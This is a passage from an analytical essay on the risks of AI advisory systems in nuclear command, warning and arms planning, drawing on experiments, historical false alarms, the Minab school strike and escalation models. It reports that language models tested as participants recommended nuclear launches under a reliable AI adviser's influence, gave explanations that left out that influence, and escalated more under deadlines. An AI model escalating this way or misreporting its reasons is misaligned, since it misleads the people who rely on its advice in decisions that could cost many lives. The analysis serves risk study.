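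The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the young members of the public made almost no distinction. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but an officer in a warning centre would have to accept it without being able to check it.

Experienced military personnel may trust an AI less than they trust human sources. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system used to select targets. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. The researchers found no automation bias. The comparison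 shows which source participants preferred, but someone who prefers human sources may still miss a particular AI error.

A reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) objects that the personnel may have been more careful because researchers were watching. The comment contrasts the result with reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think such reports were probably wrong, and that the Israeli military's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, any excessive reliance on the AI came from policy, and testing individuals for bias would not reveal it.

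Nuclear specialists have also shown distrust. Players in a tabletop exercise on AI in NC3 had more confidence in human advisers than in machines (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*). Wehsener and colleagues expect that familiarity may reduce this distrust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are probably the sample closest to the people who brief national leaders. The officers trusted AI more in strategic deliberations if it was precise, served non-lethal purposes and remained under some human control. But the survey dates from October 2023 and measured what officers said about trust, which may differ from how they would act on a warning.

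### A false warning about North Korea

The experiment closest to a nuclear launch decision is Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*. Tao gave 113 people five imaginary crises and asked them each time whether the United States should launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike on North Korea. They had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators and decide. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that Tao had manipulated and presented as the output of an LLM trained on military data.

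After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. One group's AI did well in all four, while the other's failed badly once, reporting a high risk when the indicators showed a low one. In the fifth crisis the indicators again looked fairly harmless, but both groups' AI gave a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis |
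|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| AI that had already failed once | 9.1% |

The percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. The reliable AI therefore seems to have persuaded about eight people to start a nuclear war, although two-thirds of its group still refused.

Tao lists several reasons for caution. Most participants (68 percent) had no significant relevant expertise, and no group received the same warning from a human adviser, who might have been just as persuasive. Nearly 9 percent launched without any AI warning, which suggests that some people did not take the decision as seriously as a president would. On the other hand, a real officer might trust the software more, having seen it work well for years rather than in four practice crises.

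### When people trust the machine

Past accuracy may be the most troublesome condition, because governments will only want warning software that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. Both could be right, because the effect probably depends on the kind of experience. Officers could become less watchful after years of seeing a system succeed, but more watchful if they see it fail in training.

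Time pressure makes a machine's assessment harder to check, but whether a person follows the assessment also depends on what they do by default. Someone with two minutes left might accept the machine's conclusion or might refuse to act on anything so uncertain.

Accountability could affect leaders and officers differently. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make a leader reluctant to launch on a doubtful warning. But an officer whose job is to report alarms passes them on routinely and would have to justify overruling the machine. After Stanislav Petrov rejected the Soviet false alarm of 1983, his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep a proper log.

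### What let people doubt the machine

In the three best-known false alarms, people had evidence that did not come from the part of the system that had failed.

| False alarm | What the machine reported | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, Greenland, October 1960 | A Soviet missile attack, with 99.9 percent certainty | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, and the radar had only just entered service |
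| NORAD, November 1979 | A large Soviet attack, which came from a training tape | Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles |
| Soviet satellite warning, September 1983 | Five American missiles | Five was too few for a first strike, ground radars saw nothing, and Petrov knew that the new system had flaws |

The doubts sometimes came too late to prevent some escalation. In 1979, before officers had established that the alarm was false, American fighter jets took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Petrov had to decide before he could be sure, as he later admitted.

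An AI system that merged satellite data, radar data and news about foreign leaders might have rejected all three alarms by itself. But when such a system made a mistake, it might already have used the evidence that would otherwise have made an officer suspicious. The officer would see only the system's conclusion, not that the satellite had indicated missiles while the radar had not.

A fluent written assessment might also be harder to doubt than a blip, because it can include answers to objections. In 1983, it could have included the claims that five missiles might be enough to kill the Soviet leadership and that ground radars would not detect them for several more minutes. Neither claim is absurd, and Petrov would have had little time to find the flaw in the argument.

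There is some indirect evidence that explanations make people trust a machine more. In the Israeli experiments, participants given more detailed information no longer preferred human sources. According to the study's abstract, the explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation, so the extra trust may have been justified. But explanations can mislead. Tao gave the same crises to GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, as if it were a participant. In the fifth crisis, it launched in nine of ten runs with the reliable AI adviser and in none of the runs without an adviser. In five of those nine launches, its explanation did not mention the adviser and described the warning data themselves as looking dangerous.

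Unlike a blip, text contains claims people can check. For example, an officer can check a claim that launchers have left a particular base by asking for a photograph of the base. Asking the model again may also help, since models often give different answers to the same question. None of these experiments showed one group a false alarm as a signal and another group the same alarm as a written argument, so the size of the effect is unknown.

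We cannot tell from history how often people reject false alarms, either. Even if people believed such alarms 63 percent of the time, they would have a 5 percent chance of rejecting all three alarms. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, since every alarm in it ended without a nuclear war.

### The school in Minab

In conventional war, the cases that end badly become known. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, on a site that had once been part of a military compound. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that 123 children died, and a UN-backed mission counted more than 150 dead in all.

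Most of what the public knows about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from officials who described an unreleased internal Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, satellite images had shown changes at the site for almost a decade, and walls, separate entrances and a playground were visible years before the attack. An analyst noticed some of this in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

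The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to process intelligence and, according to press reports, to generate and prioritise targets. Officials said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake.

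If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of an alert as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The software's maker says that finding such faults was not its job. The experiments described above mostly concern errors of commission, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could not detect omissions. The cadets' good results are therefore weak evidence that they would have noticed the school.

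No published evidence shows that AI chose the school by itself. It is also not publicly known whether Maven put the school on a target list or ranked it highly, what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens, or how long they looked. The database was wrong, so human planners could have made the same mistake without AI.

AI may still have contributed by making the pace possible. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every minute and a half. Before the war, 20 people in an American army corps using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With fewer people and less time per target, there are fewer chances to notice a playground. But the officials also blamed human decisions to order an overwhelming assault and to cut the staff who work to protect civilians.

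Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. These changes could catch the next outdated record, but they could also give staff more reason to assume that the software will catch it.

A president considering a nuclear strike would give it far more attention than any of those 1,000 targets received. The more relevant danger is probably flawed information behind the decision. For example, an outdated entry about a missile base could pass through several AI summaries, and each reader might assume the software had already checked it.

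### Protecting independent judgement

One safeguard is to make people record their own assessment before they see the AI's. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports an attack in 5 percent of false alarms, and an officer working alone makes the same mistake in 10 percent. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.5 percent of cases. If the officer sees the AI's answer first, adopts it half the time and judges independently the other half, both will be wrong in 2.75 percent, more than five times as often.

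The evidence for having officers commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's advice is incomplete. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show how many more people would have answered wrongly without this safeguard. Committing to an answer could also make officers reluctant to change it when the AI is right. And if AI has already filtered the data they see, their first judgement is less independent of the AI than it seems.

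Governments could also require every AI assessment to include rival explanations, much as the American advisory board wanted human analysts to do in 1990. An LLM can write these in seconds, but a model that favours one explanation may write weak versions of the others. Tao recommends using several systems with different training and not letting them see one another's output, because models, like people, can be swayed by an AI's advice. With the reliable AI adviser, GPT-4 went from launching in none of its ten runs of the fifth crisis to launching in four. Both models Tao tested are now obsolete, but a person or program that has read the first model's conclusion is a poor check on it.

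A stated probability can mislead as easily as it informs. In Tao's fifth crisis, the AI displayed a 67 percent chance that an attack was coming. Participants tended to launch once they put the risk above about 61 percent, so accepting the displayed figure would have put them just over that threshold. A probability is more useful if the display also shows which sensors it rests on, what would change it and how often similar estimates have been right, though no such track record exists for nuclear attacks.

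Another proposal is to let AI organise information without ranking the options. The way options are presented affects decisions about nuclear weapons. In a survey experiment described in Scientific American, people's willingness to use them against Iran changed a great deal with the presentation. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) also found that these decisions depend heavily on context and the individual, so the same ranking might sway one leader and not another.

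Removing the ranking would leave other influences, because a person or system must still choose which options to list. It would also lose any benefit from good recommendations. Tao's participants saw the risk estimate and the recommendation together, so that experiment cannot show which one caused the harm. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a medical study, used a design that could separate the two effects. Clinicians worked through 12 emergencies: three without AI, three with AI information only, and six with information and a recommendation. Military researchers could run the same comparison with missile-warning crews.

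Showing people an AI failure in training has the most direct support, because a single bad mistake by the AI in Tao's experiment reduced launches to the level of the group without AI. But people who had learned to ignore the AI completely would have done equally well on that test. A fair test would also include a real attack that only the AI spotted, to see whether people who had watched the AI fail would miss the attack.

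The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to conduct fail-safe reviews, searching their own nuclear forces and warning systems for ways they could lead to mistaken or unauthorised use. These reviews could test crews as well as software by planting false AI assessments in exercises, without telling the crews, and counting how many they pass on. This would take many exercises, because a crew that rejected 20 planted warnings in a row might still accept as many as 14 percent of them in the long run. To show with similar confidence that the rate was below 1 percent, reviewers would need about 300 consecutive rejections.

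## How a mistaken assessment could lead to a panicked launch

A leader who receives a false warning can still wait to see whether any missiles land. The main reason not to wait is the fear that an attack would destroy the means of responding. A panicked launch is one that a leader orders out of this fear, even if calmly. If the leader would have fired even with a week to think, the launch is not panicked in this sense.

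### How many minutes leaders have

A missile from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service. Welna (2017) reports that an early-warning team in Colorado has three of those minutes to decide whether the missile is real. Officials then have to reach the president, and crews need time to carry out an order. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Welna that the system was built to "bypass almost everyone".

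These limits apply only if a president wants to launch before the incoming missiles land, a policy known as launch under attack. But a president might feel bound by them anyway. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which studied the problem at Congress's request, describes a common worry that a president would have too little time to make an adequately informed decision.

Soviet leaders had even less warning for much of the Cold War. The table gives estimates by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which investigated the 1983 war scare.

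| Attack on the Soviet Union | Warning before the early 1980s | Warning by late 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| American land-based missiles | About 13 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 5 to 15 minutes | A little over 15 minutes |
| Pershing II missiles in West Germany | Not yet deployed | About 8 minutes, by Soviet reckoning |

The Soviet Union had gained time by building new radars and satellites, but believed it lost that time when NATO deployed the Pershing II. That belief rested partly on a mistaken technical assessment. Warsaw Pact sources gave the missile a range of 2,500 kilometres, but it could fly only 1,800, which was not far enough to reach Moscow from its planned sites.

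After confirming an attack, Soviet leaders would usually have had at most ten minutes to confer, agree and issue commands, perhaps while moving to a bunker. If time was extremely short, the general secretary alone could order a launch. Three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the head of the Soviet general staff seems to have publicly doubted that such old and sick leaders would decide in time.

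China is building the equipment for a fast response. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) says Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. That would leave about 26 minutes of a 30-minute flight to check the warning, decide and fire. China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles meant for this kind of counterstrike.

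### When firing looks better than waiting

Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let F be the cost of firing on a false alarm, and M the cost of waiting when the attack is real. Firing is a mistake only if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Waiting is a mistake only if the attack is real, so its expected cost is p × M. Firing looks better when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

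If F is nine times M, the leader should fire only if the chance of a real attack is above 90 percent. If F and M are equal, the threshold is 50 percent.

M is easy to overestimate. It includes only what an early launch would have saved, such as missiles that the attack would destroy in their silos, or the leader's ability to give an order at all. It excludes the destruction caused by warheads already in flight, because they will land whether or not the leader fires. F includes an entire nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. For a country that can still retaliate the next day, F should be enormously larger than M. If it is 999 times as large, the threshold is 99.9 percent.

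In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, worked out a similar threshold for a deliberate first strike. He called it the "critical risk", the probability of an enemy attack above which a government would rather strike than wait. If one side could destroy most of the other's weapons by striking first, the critical risk is low. Even ambiguous signs of an attack, of the kind every warning system occasionally produces, could then make a strike look rational.

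AI advice can change both a leader's estimate of the chance that an attack is real and how high that chance must be before the leader launches. Suppose software estimates the chance at 70 percent. A leader with a threshold of 90 percent waits. But if a second program reports that most of the country's missiles will be destroyed in 11 minutes and that the enemy may have located the country's submarines, the leader may conclude that waiting during a real attack would be as bad as launching by mistake. The threshold then drops to 50 percent, and the same 70 percent estimate seems to justify a launch.

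An error about how many weapons would survive an attack may be harder to catch than an error about whether an attack is under way. Radar can confirm or contradict a report of missiles, but no sensor can show in advance how many submarines would survive. An AI system could also create pressure to launch without recommending it, for example by displaying a table of expected losses or a clock counting down to impact. LLMs may be susceptible to time pressure too, since GPT-5.2 escalated much further in simulated crises that had a deadline.

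### Reciprocal fear

An enemy's intentions, treated as fixed so far, also depend on what it thinks the other side will do. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) illustrates the problem with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and either could fire in self-defence. Schelling called the international version the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

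Schelling tried to prove that such fears would feed on each other in a gradual spiral between two perfectly rational players, and found that they don't. In one of his examples, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being the victim of surprise −0.5. A side loses 0.5 by wrongly attacking and the same by wrongly holding back, so it should attack only if it thinks the other side is more than 50 percent likely to attack. If each side has a known 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, both can see that neither has a reason to strike first, and the fear goes no further. If the chance is 80 percent, both attack immediately.

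This is a real objection to careless claims about escalation spirals, but it depends on both sides knowing the true chances and trusting each other's calculations. Schelling found three ways the fears could still build on each other. People may get nervous and notice each other's nervousness. A government may decide by something like a vote, with more officials favouring an attack as fear rises. Or a government may respond to danger by adjusting its warning system.

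Every warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, for example by mistaking a seagull for an attacking plane. A government that fears an attack will want to avoid missing one, so it will accept weaker evidence as a warning and get more false alarms. Its rival is then more likely to be attacked by mistake and has reason to make the same adjustment. The danger to both governments increases, even though both may be acting sensibly. In modern warning software, this adjustment could be a change to a single number in a settings file.

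A toy model shows how much the strength of the reaction matters. Let each side's fear be p, its estimate of the chance that the other will attack during the crisis, and suppose that:

p = a + b × (the other side's fear)

Here a is the fear of attack each side would have if the other were completely calm, and b is how strongly it reacts to the other's fear. If both sides are alike and b is below 1, their fear settles at a / (1 − b). With a at 2 percent, it settles at 4 percent when b is 0.5, 20 percent when b is 0.9, and 40 percent when b is 0.95. If b is 1 or more, their fear keeps rising until both sides feel certain of an attack.

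Nobody has measured a or b in a real crisis, and fear may not follow a linear rule. The model is useful only for showing that a modest change in b can matter more than the original cause of the fear. The speed of each round also matters. With b at 0.9, fear that starts at 2 percent takes 21 further rounds of reaction to pass 18 percent. Diplomats have three weeks to intervene if each round takes a day of meetings and cables, but three and a half hours if two sets of software update their estimates every ten minutes.

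### How two advisory systems could raise the fear

Many precautions look the same as preparations for an attack. A government that fears a first strike may move its launchers out of their bases, send submarines to sea and take its leaders to a bunker, and a government planning a first strike would do the same. Software that monitors these signs will detect more of them than human analysts could, and sooner. If it treats each one as evidence of an attack, it raises b. Chaudhry and Klein call the resulting loop between rival AI systems artificial escalation.

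An assessment is especially likely to go wrong if it leaves out what its own side has done. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, many US officials said they could not match secret American military activity during the war scare with Soviet moves that might have been responses to it. Commanders had a lot of freedom in how they ran their exercises, and some ran them more aggressively than others. During Able Archer 83, some American aircraft reportedly taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. An analyst who didn't know this would have had trouble explaining why Soviet aircraft went on alert.

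An AI system could judge a rival's movements more accurately if it had data on both sides. It might point out that the rival's launchers left their base two hours after an American bomber exercise began, as they had after the last three exercises. But governments keep information about their own most sensitive operations in separate, highly classified systems. An advisory program that receives data on everything the enemy does but little of what its own side does will tend to interpret the enemy's actions as hostile.

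Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, thinks such a misreading is more likely to happen in a regional war than to come without warning. In Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026), he warns that one side, with very little time to decide, could mistake a military move for preparation for a total attack and respond on a far greater scale than the other expected.

### Advice to strike before the other side fires

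"Left of launch" operations make the problem worse by moving the decision to before any missile has left the ground. The New Republic traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy. At first the term covered methods other than physical attack, and The New Republic says these helped disrupt North Korean missile tests under President Obama. It now also covers air and missile strikes on launchers.

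A recommendation to strike missile launchers before they fire rests on weaker evidence than a missile warning does. Satellites can detect missiles in flight, but before launch the software has to infer an intent to fire from fuel trucks, radio traffic and troop movements. The deadline for deciding is also less clear, because a crew that is ready to launch may fire in five minutes or never. A program that waits for better evidence may recommend the strike too late, so its designers have a reason to let it recommend one early.

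Even a well-informed strike would probably leave some launchers intact. If it had a 90 percent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, independently of the others, it would have only a 12 percent chance of destroying all 20. On average two would survive, and their crews would have strong reason to fire.

A state that believes its rival can locate all its missiles may also use them rather than risk losing them. In terms of the threshold, this belief raises M. Chaudhry and Klein note that the danger comes from imagined as well as actual progress in surveillance. The New Republic reports that Shanahan considers widespread AI tracking of other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising.

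Plans for a large nuclear strike on an enemy's forces also give that enemy a reason to launch early. Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that the American goal of "damage limitation", destroying as many enemy weapons as possible before they launch, encourages Russia and China to fire sooner in a crisis. According to the paper, Colby wants to give this goal less weight and add options for regional nuclear war. Giving damage limitation less weight would reduce the pressure on rivals to launch early, but adding regional options might not.

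### From a border clash to a launch

The following scenario combines these elements. The two countries, Aldia and Berova, and all the numbers are invented. The opening stages of such a crisis are plausible. *Strategy for a new nuclear age*, by Albertson, Amato and colleagues, reports that when India and Pakistan came close to a wider war in May 2025, the Pakistani prime minister summoned the authority in charge of the country's nuclear arsenal.

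1. **The clash.** After fighting on the border, Aldia bombs Berova's air defences. Its targeting software ranks a large radar near the top of the list because the radar guides anti-aircraft missiles. The database doesn't show that the same radar also watches for nuclear missiles. Berova now has only satellites to warn it of an attack.
2. **The precaution.** Berova moves its nuclear missile launchers into a forest to protect them from further bombing. Aldia's intelligence software reports the movement correctly but describes it as preparation for a launch. It has no access to the list of targets bombed that morning.
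3. **The alert.** Aldia's planning software recommends destroying the launchers with conventional weapons while their positions are known. The president refuses but puts nuclear bombers on alert, which looks moderate next to the option at the top of the list.
4. **The reply.** Berova's software detects the bomber alert and combines it with the loss of the radar. It concludes that Aldia may be preparing to disarm Berova, and warns that most of the launchers would not survive a first strike.
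5. **The false warning.** At 4:10 the next morning, Berova's satellite software mistakes a burning fuel depot for several missile launches. A missile from Aldia would take 12 minutes to arrive. After officers have assessed the warning and allowed time to carry out an order, Berova's leader has four minutes.

Whether the leader fires depends on how the advice of the previous two days has changed the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack. Suppose that the satellites would certainly detect a real attack, and that the chance of a false alarm at some point in the crisis is 5 percent. If Berova's leader had put the chance of an attack at 4 percent before the warning, the warning should raise the estimate to 45 percent. If mutual suspicion had already raised the estimate to 20 percent, as in the toy model, the same warning would raise it to 83 percent. This is the base-rate effect again,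 but here the two sides' reactions to each other have changed the starting estimate.

| Chance of an attack after the warning | Threshold of 90% | Threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (fear of 4% beforehand) | Wait | Wait |
| 83% (fear of 20% beforehand) | Wait | Fire |

Berova launches only if the advice has both raised the fear and lowered the threshold for launching. No program in the story recommended using a nuclear weapon, and most of the individual reports would look accurate or at least reasonable to an investigator.

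Human staff could have made the same mistakes. In step 2, an analyst who had read the morning's strike report might have guessed why the launchers moved, but better software with access to the same report could have too.

### Whether leaders really need to hurry

The strongest reply to this argument is that a leader with secure second-strike forces can wait. American missile submarines can stay hidden at sea for long periods, so no first strike could reliably destroy them. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that nothing obliges a president to launch on warning, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that the United States need not rely on launching under attack. For such a country, M is small and the threshold is close to 100 percent. Ellsberg noted that if the other side's forces were survivable enough, a government might prefer to wait even when certain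 of an attack, because striking first would gain it nothing.

Waiting also tests the warning better than any software could. Within about half an hour, the missiles have either landed or they haven't.

According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of prompt launch options argue that a president can always delay and would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack from Russia or another nation. In their view, having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence without forcing anyone to hurry.

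But secure submarines protect the weapons better than they protect the people who give the orders. The Congressional Research Service treats the possible loss of the command system as a more important reason for haste than the possible loss of the missiles. Soviet leaders had a similar problem because only they could release the codes that permitted a launch. If they died or lost contact before doing so, the whole arsenal would probably "sit by, helpless", in the Board's words. So if an adviser, human or machine, tells a leader that communications will fail in eight minutes, the leader has a reason to hurry however many submarines the country has.

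Many nuclear forces are also less secure than the American one. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had only about 15 to 18 percent of its missile submarines on patrol or on the way to their patrol areas, and none of its long-range bombers were ready for immediate take-off. It made up for this by keeping about 95 percent of its silo-based missile force ready to fire within minutes. According to the Board, the vulnerability of the other weapons made the silos' readiness necessary. Su and colleagues expect AI could create the same pressure today, because a state that fears for its second-strike forces may adopt a policy of launching on warning.

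The risk of a panicked launch ultimately depends on whether the leader believes the country's nuclear forces are secure. Colby (2026), in *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, insists that the United States must have secure second-strike forces, and American leaders have good grounds to think it does. An AI assessment that a rival had begun to track American submarines could weaken that confidence, even if the assessment was wrong. This part of the danger seems small for the United States, larger for China and Russia, and probably largest for countries that have few weapons and are close to their rivals.

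### Remedies that add time

The most direct remedy is to stop relying on launch under attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters argue that a president who couldn't launch in haste would necessarily have time to wait for better information. The 2022 American policy said the country did not need to launch quickly, but it left missiles ready to fire within minutes, so a president could still be persuaded to launch quickly. Taking the missiles off alert would remove that option, but a government might put them back on alert in a crisis, and its rival's software would probably report this as preparation for an attack.

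Another proposal, "decide under attack", would let the president order retaliation after a warning, but the military would not carry out the order until a set hour. The president could cancel it if no missiles landed. If the attack was real, surviving forces would retaliate even if the president had died. This addresses the leader's fear of losing the chance to respond, because the order would already be in place. Dumbacher doubts that the military will adopt the proposal, citing problems with deterring enemies and reassuring allies. Another risk is that communications could fail after a false alarm, in which case the cancellation might not get through and the strike could start a war.

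Both proposals need forces that can survive an attack. In the 1960s, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted weapons that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights start flashing. Ellsberg added that submarines and well-protected missiles give their owner time, but reduce the rival's time if they also make a first strike more effective. The ideal weapon is therefore hard to destroy and not much use for a surprise attack.

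Hotlines do little to change the threshold, but they can reduce the fear on both sides. Schelling observed that if the householder and the burglar could talk and check each other's understanding, they could agree not to shoot. In the scenario, a call on the first night might have explained why the launchers had moved. A call at 4:12 on the last morning would have been less useful, because a government would deny a surprise attack whether or not it had launched one.

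Chaudhry and Klein recommend expanding American hotlines with rivals, and the Institute for Security and Technology is developing a crisis communications system called CATALINK, which Cortino (2026) mentions among the institute's projects in *IST at STRATCOM*. But these channels are of little use unless the other side answers. The Department of Defense complains that China suspended its arms control consultations with the United States in April 2024 and has no interest in giving regular notice of missile tests. China did notify Washington before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific that September. Advance notice takes almost no effort and leaves warning crews with one less launch to explain.

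Some measures can reduce fear on both sides without the rival's agreement. In the toy model, fear settles at 20 percent when b is 0.9 on both sides. If only one side lowered its b to 0.5, for instance by making its software consider defensive explanations for every move, its own fear would settle at about 5.5 percent and its rival's at about 7 percent.

Schelling also argued that a country can benefit from improving its enemy's warning system at its own expense, or from limiting its own ability to attack by surprise in a way the enemy can see. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it. For Aldia, this might have meant sharing launch data with Berova after bombing its radar or, before the war, giving up strikes on nuclear launchers. Governments will find such steps hard to accept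 during a conflict, and Berova might not have trusted the data. But Berova had few secure weapons and only four minutes, so only Aldia could have provided much of the extra time it needed.

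## Advice on modernisation and arms control

Berova's lack of secure weapons would have resulted from peacetime government decisions about which weapons to build and which limits to accept. Modernisation means replacing or improving nuclear weapons, their delivery systems or NC3, sometimes while increasing their numbers. AI advice can raise the risk of war even in peacetime, when there is no alarm or deadline, by favouring more or faster weapons or by advising against limits on them.

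No public evidence shows that AI advice has changed the size of an arsenal. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, assume that AI is still used in NC3 mainly for support work such as maintenance and training. But comparing nuclear forces is ordinary analytical work, and officials may trust software to do it long before they trust software in a crisis.

### How advice could lead to more weapons

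A planner who doesn't know how many missiles a rival has will often plan for the highest plausible number, because having too few weapons seems worse than having too many. For example, Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, estimates that China has about 400 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) but 550 launchers for them. Software that assumed the worst would count a missile in each of the 550 launchers.

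The effect of those 150 extra launchers depends on how the planner measures adequacy. A common Cold War method was to count the warheads needed to destroy a list of targets. If each warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 91 percent chance and three a 97 percent chance. A planner who wants 95 percent certainty therefore needs three per silo, or 450 more warheads for 150 silos that may be empty. If the planner asked instead whether enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate, empty silos would not raise the requirement. A model that learned from Cold War writing may use the first measure without mentioning the second.

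Models also learn from some text written to sell weapons. Kristensen and Korda list corporate lobbying and media hype among the causes of modernisation, along with ageing equipment, the lack of treaties and the wish for a secure second strike. The Sentinel, which is to replace the Minuteman III, will cost about 81 percent more than first projected, and officials dismissed apparently viable and possibly far cheaper alternatives before approving it. An AI system that relied on the programme's early documents would probably have repeated the low cost estimate. Such documents might also make models favour new weapons in general, but no experiment seems to have tested this.

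Advice can also leave out the rival's response. Russia is developing nuclear-powered cruise missiles and underwater drones to get around missile defences, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. An analysis that ignored these weapons would overstate the value of missile defences.

Suppose two countries have 500 launchers each, overestimate each other's forces by 20 percent and revise their plans every five years. If each tries to match what it thinks the other has, both will have about 1,040 launchers after 20 years. If each aims for only 80 percent of that estimate, both will have about 425. The error is the same in both cases, so whether it leads to an arms race depends on what share of the other's force each country considers adequate.

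### The missile gap

In late 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviets were giving their ICBM tests extremely high priority. The CIA (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from that judgement. Many Americans came to fear that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States.

In February 1960, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* gives their reasoning. With little direct evidence, they relied partly on calculating how many missiles the Soviet Union would need for various purposes. They calculated that with 400 to 500 on launchers, a Soviet attack could very likely severely damage American bomber bases. They saw no sign of such a large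 programme and chose a lower figure, but they were still guessing at Soviet goals from American ideas about targeting. They acknowledged that the calculations were "especially sensitive" to differences between their assumptions and those of Soviet planners.

The table shows how the estimates changed. The later 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last row from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

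| Date and source of estimate | Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| Later in 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Later in 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| Later in 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| Mid-1961, agencies' joint estimate | 50–100 | – |
| September 1961, agencies' joint estimate | 10–25 launchers at that time | – |

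The February 1960 forecast was roughly 6 to 20 times the September figure. Most later accounts put the real number even lower, at about four.

By September 1961 President Kennedy had already sped up the Polaris submarine and Minuteman missile programmes. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes how both the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations struggled to make policy in response to the supposed Soviet lead. But the estimates don't explain the whole American build-up. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it, and attributes it to Soviet successes in space and public comparisons of estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. The CIA had an interest in playing down its part, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the agencies corrected the error.

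American analysts then made the opposite mistake. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, their 1960s projections underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By about 1970 the Soviet Union did have more ICBMs than the United States, and the earlier mistaken belief in a Soviet lead may have contributed to this.

### What models recommend outside a crisis

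Besides crises, the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues has 25 scenarios each on arms control, whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, and how to stop another state from acquiring them. In one arms-control scenario, Russia must decide whether to join a treaty banning nuclear tests, and the model can recommend only joining or not joining. The table shows how often each model advised against cooperation.

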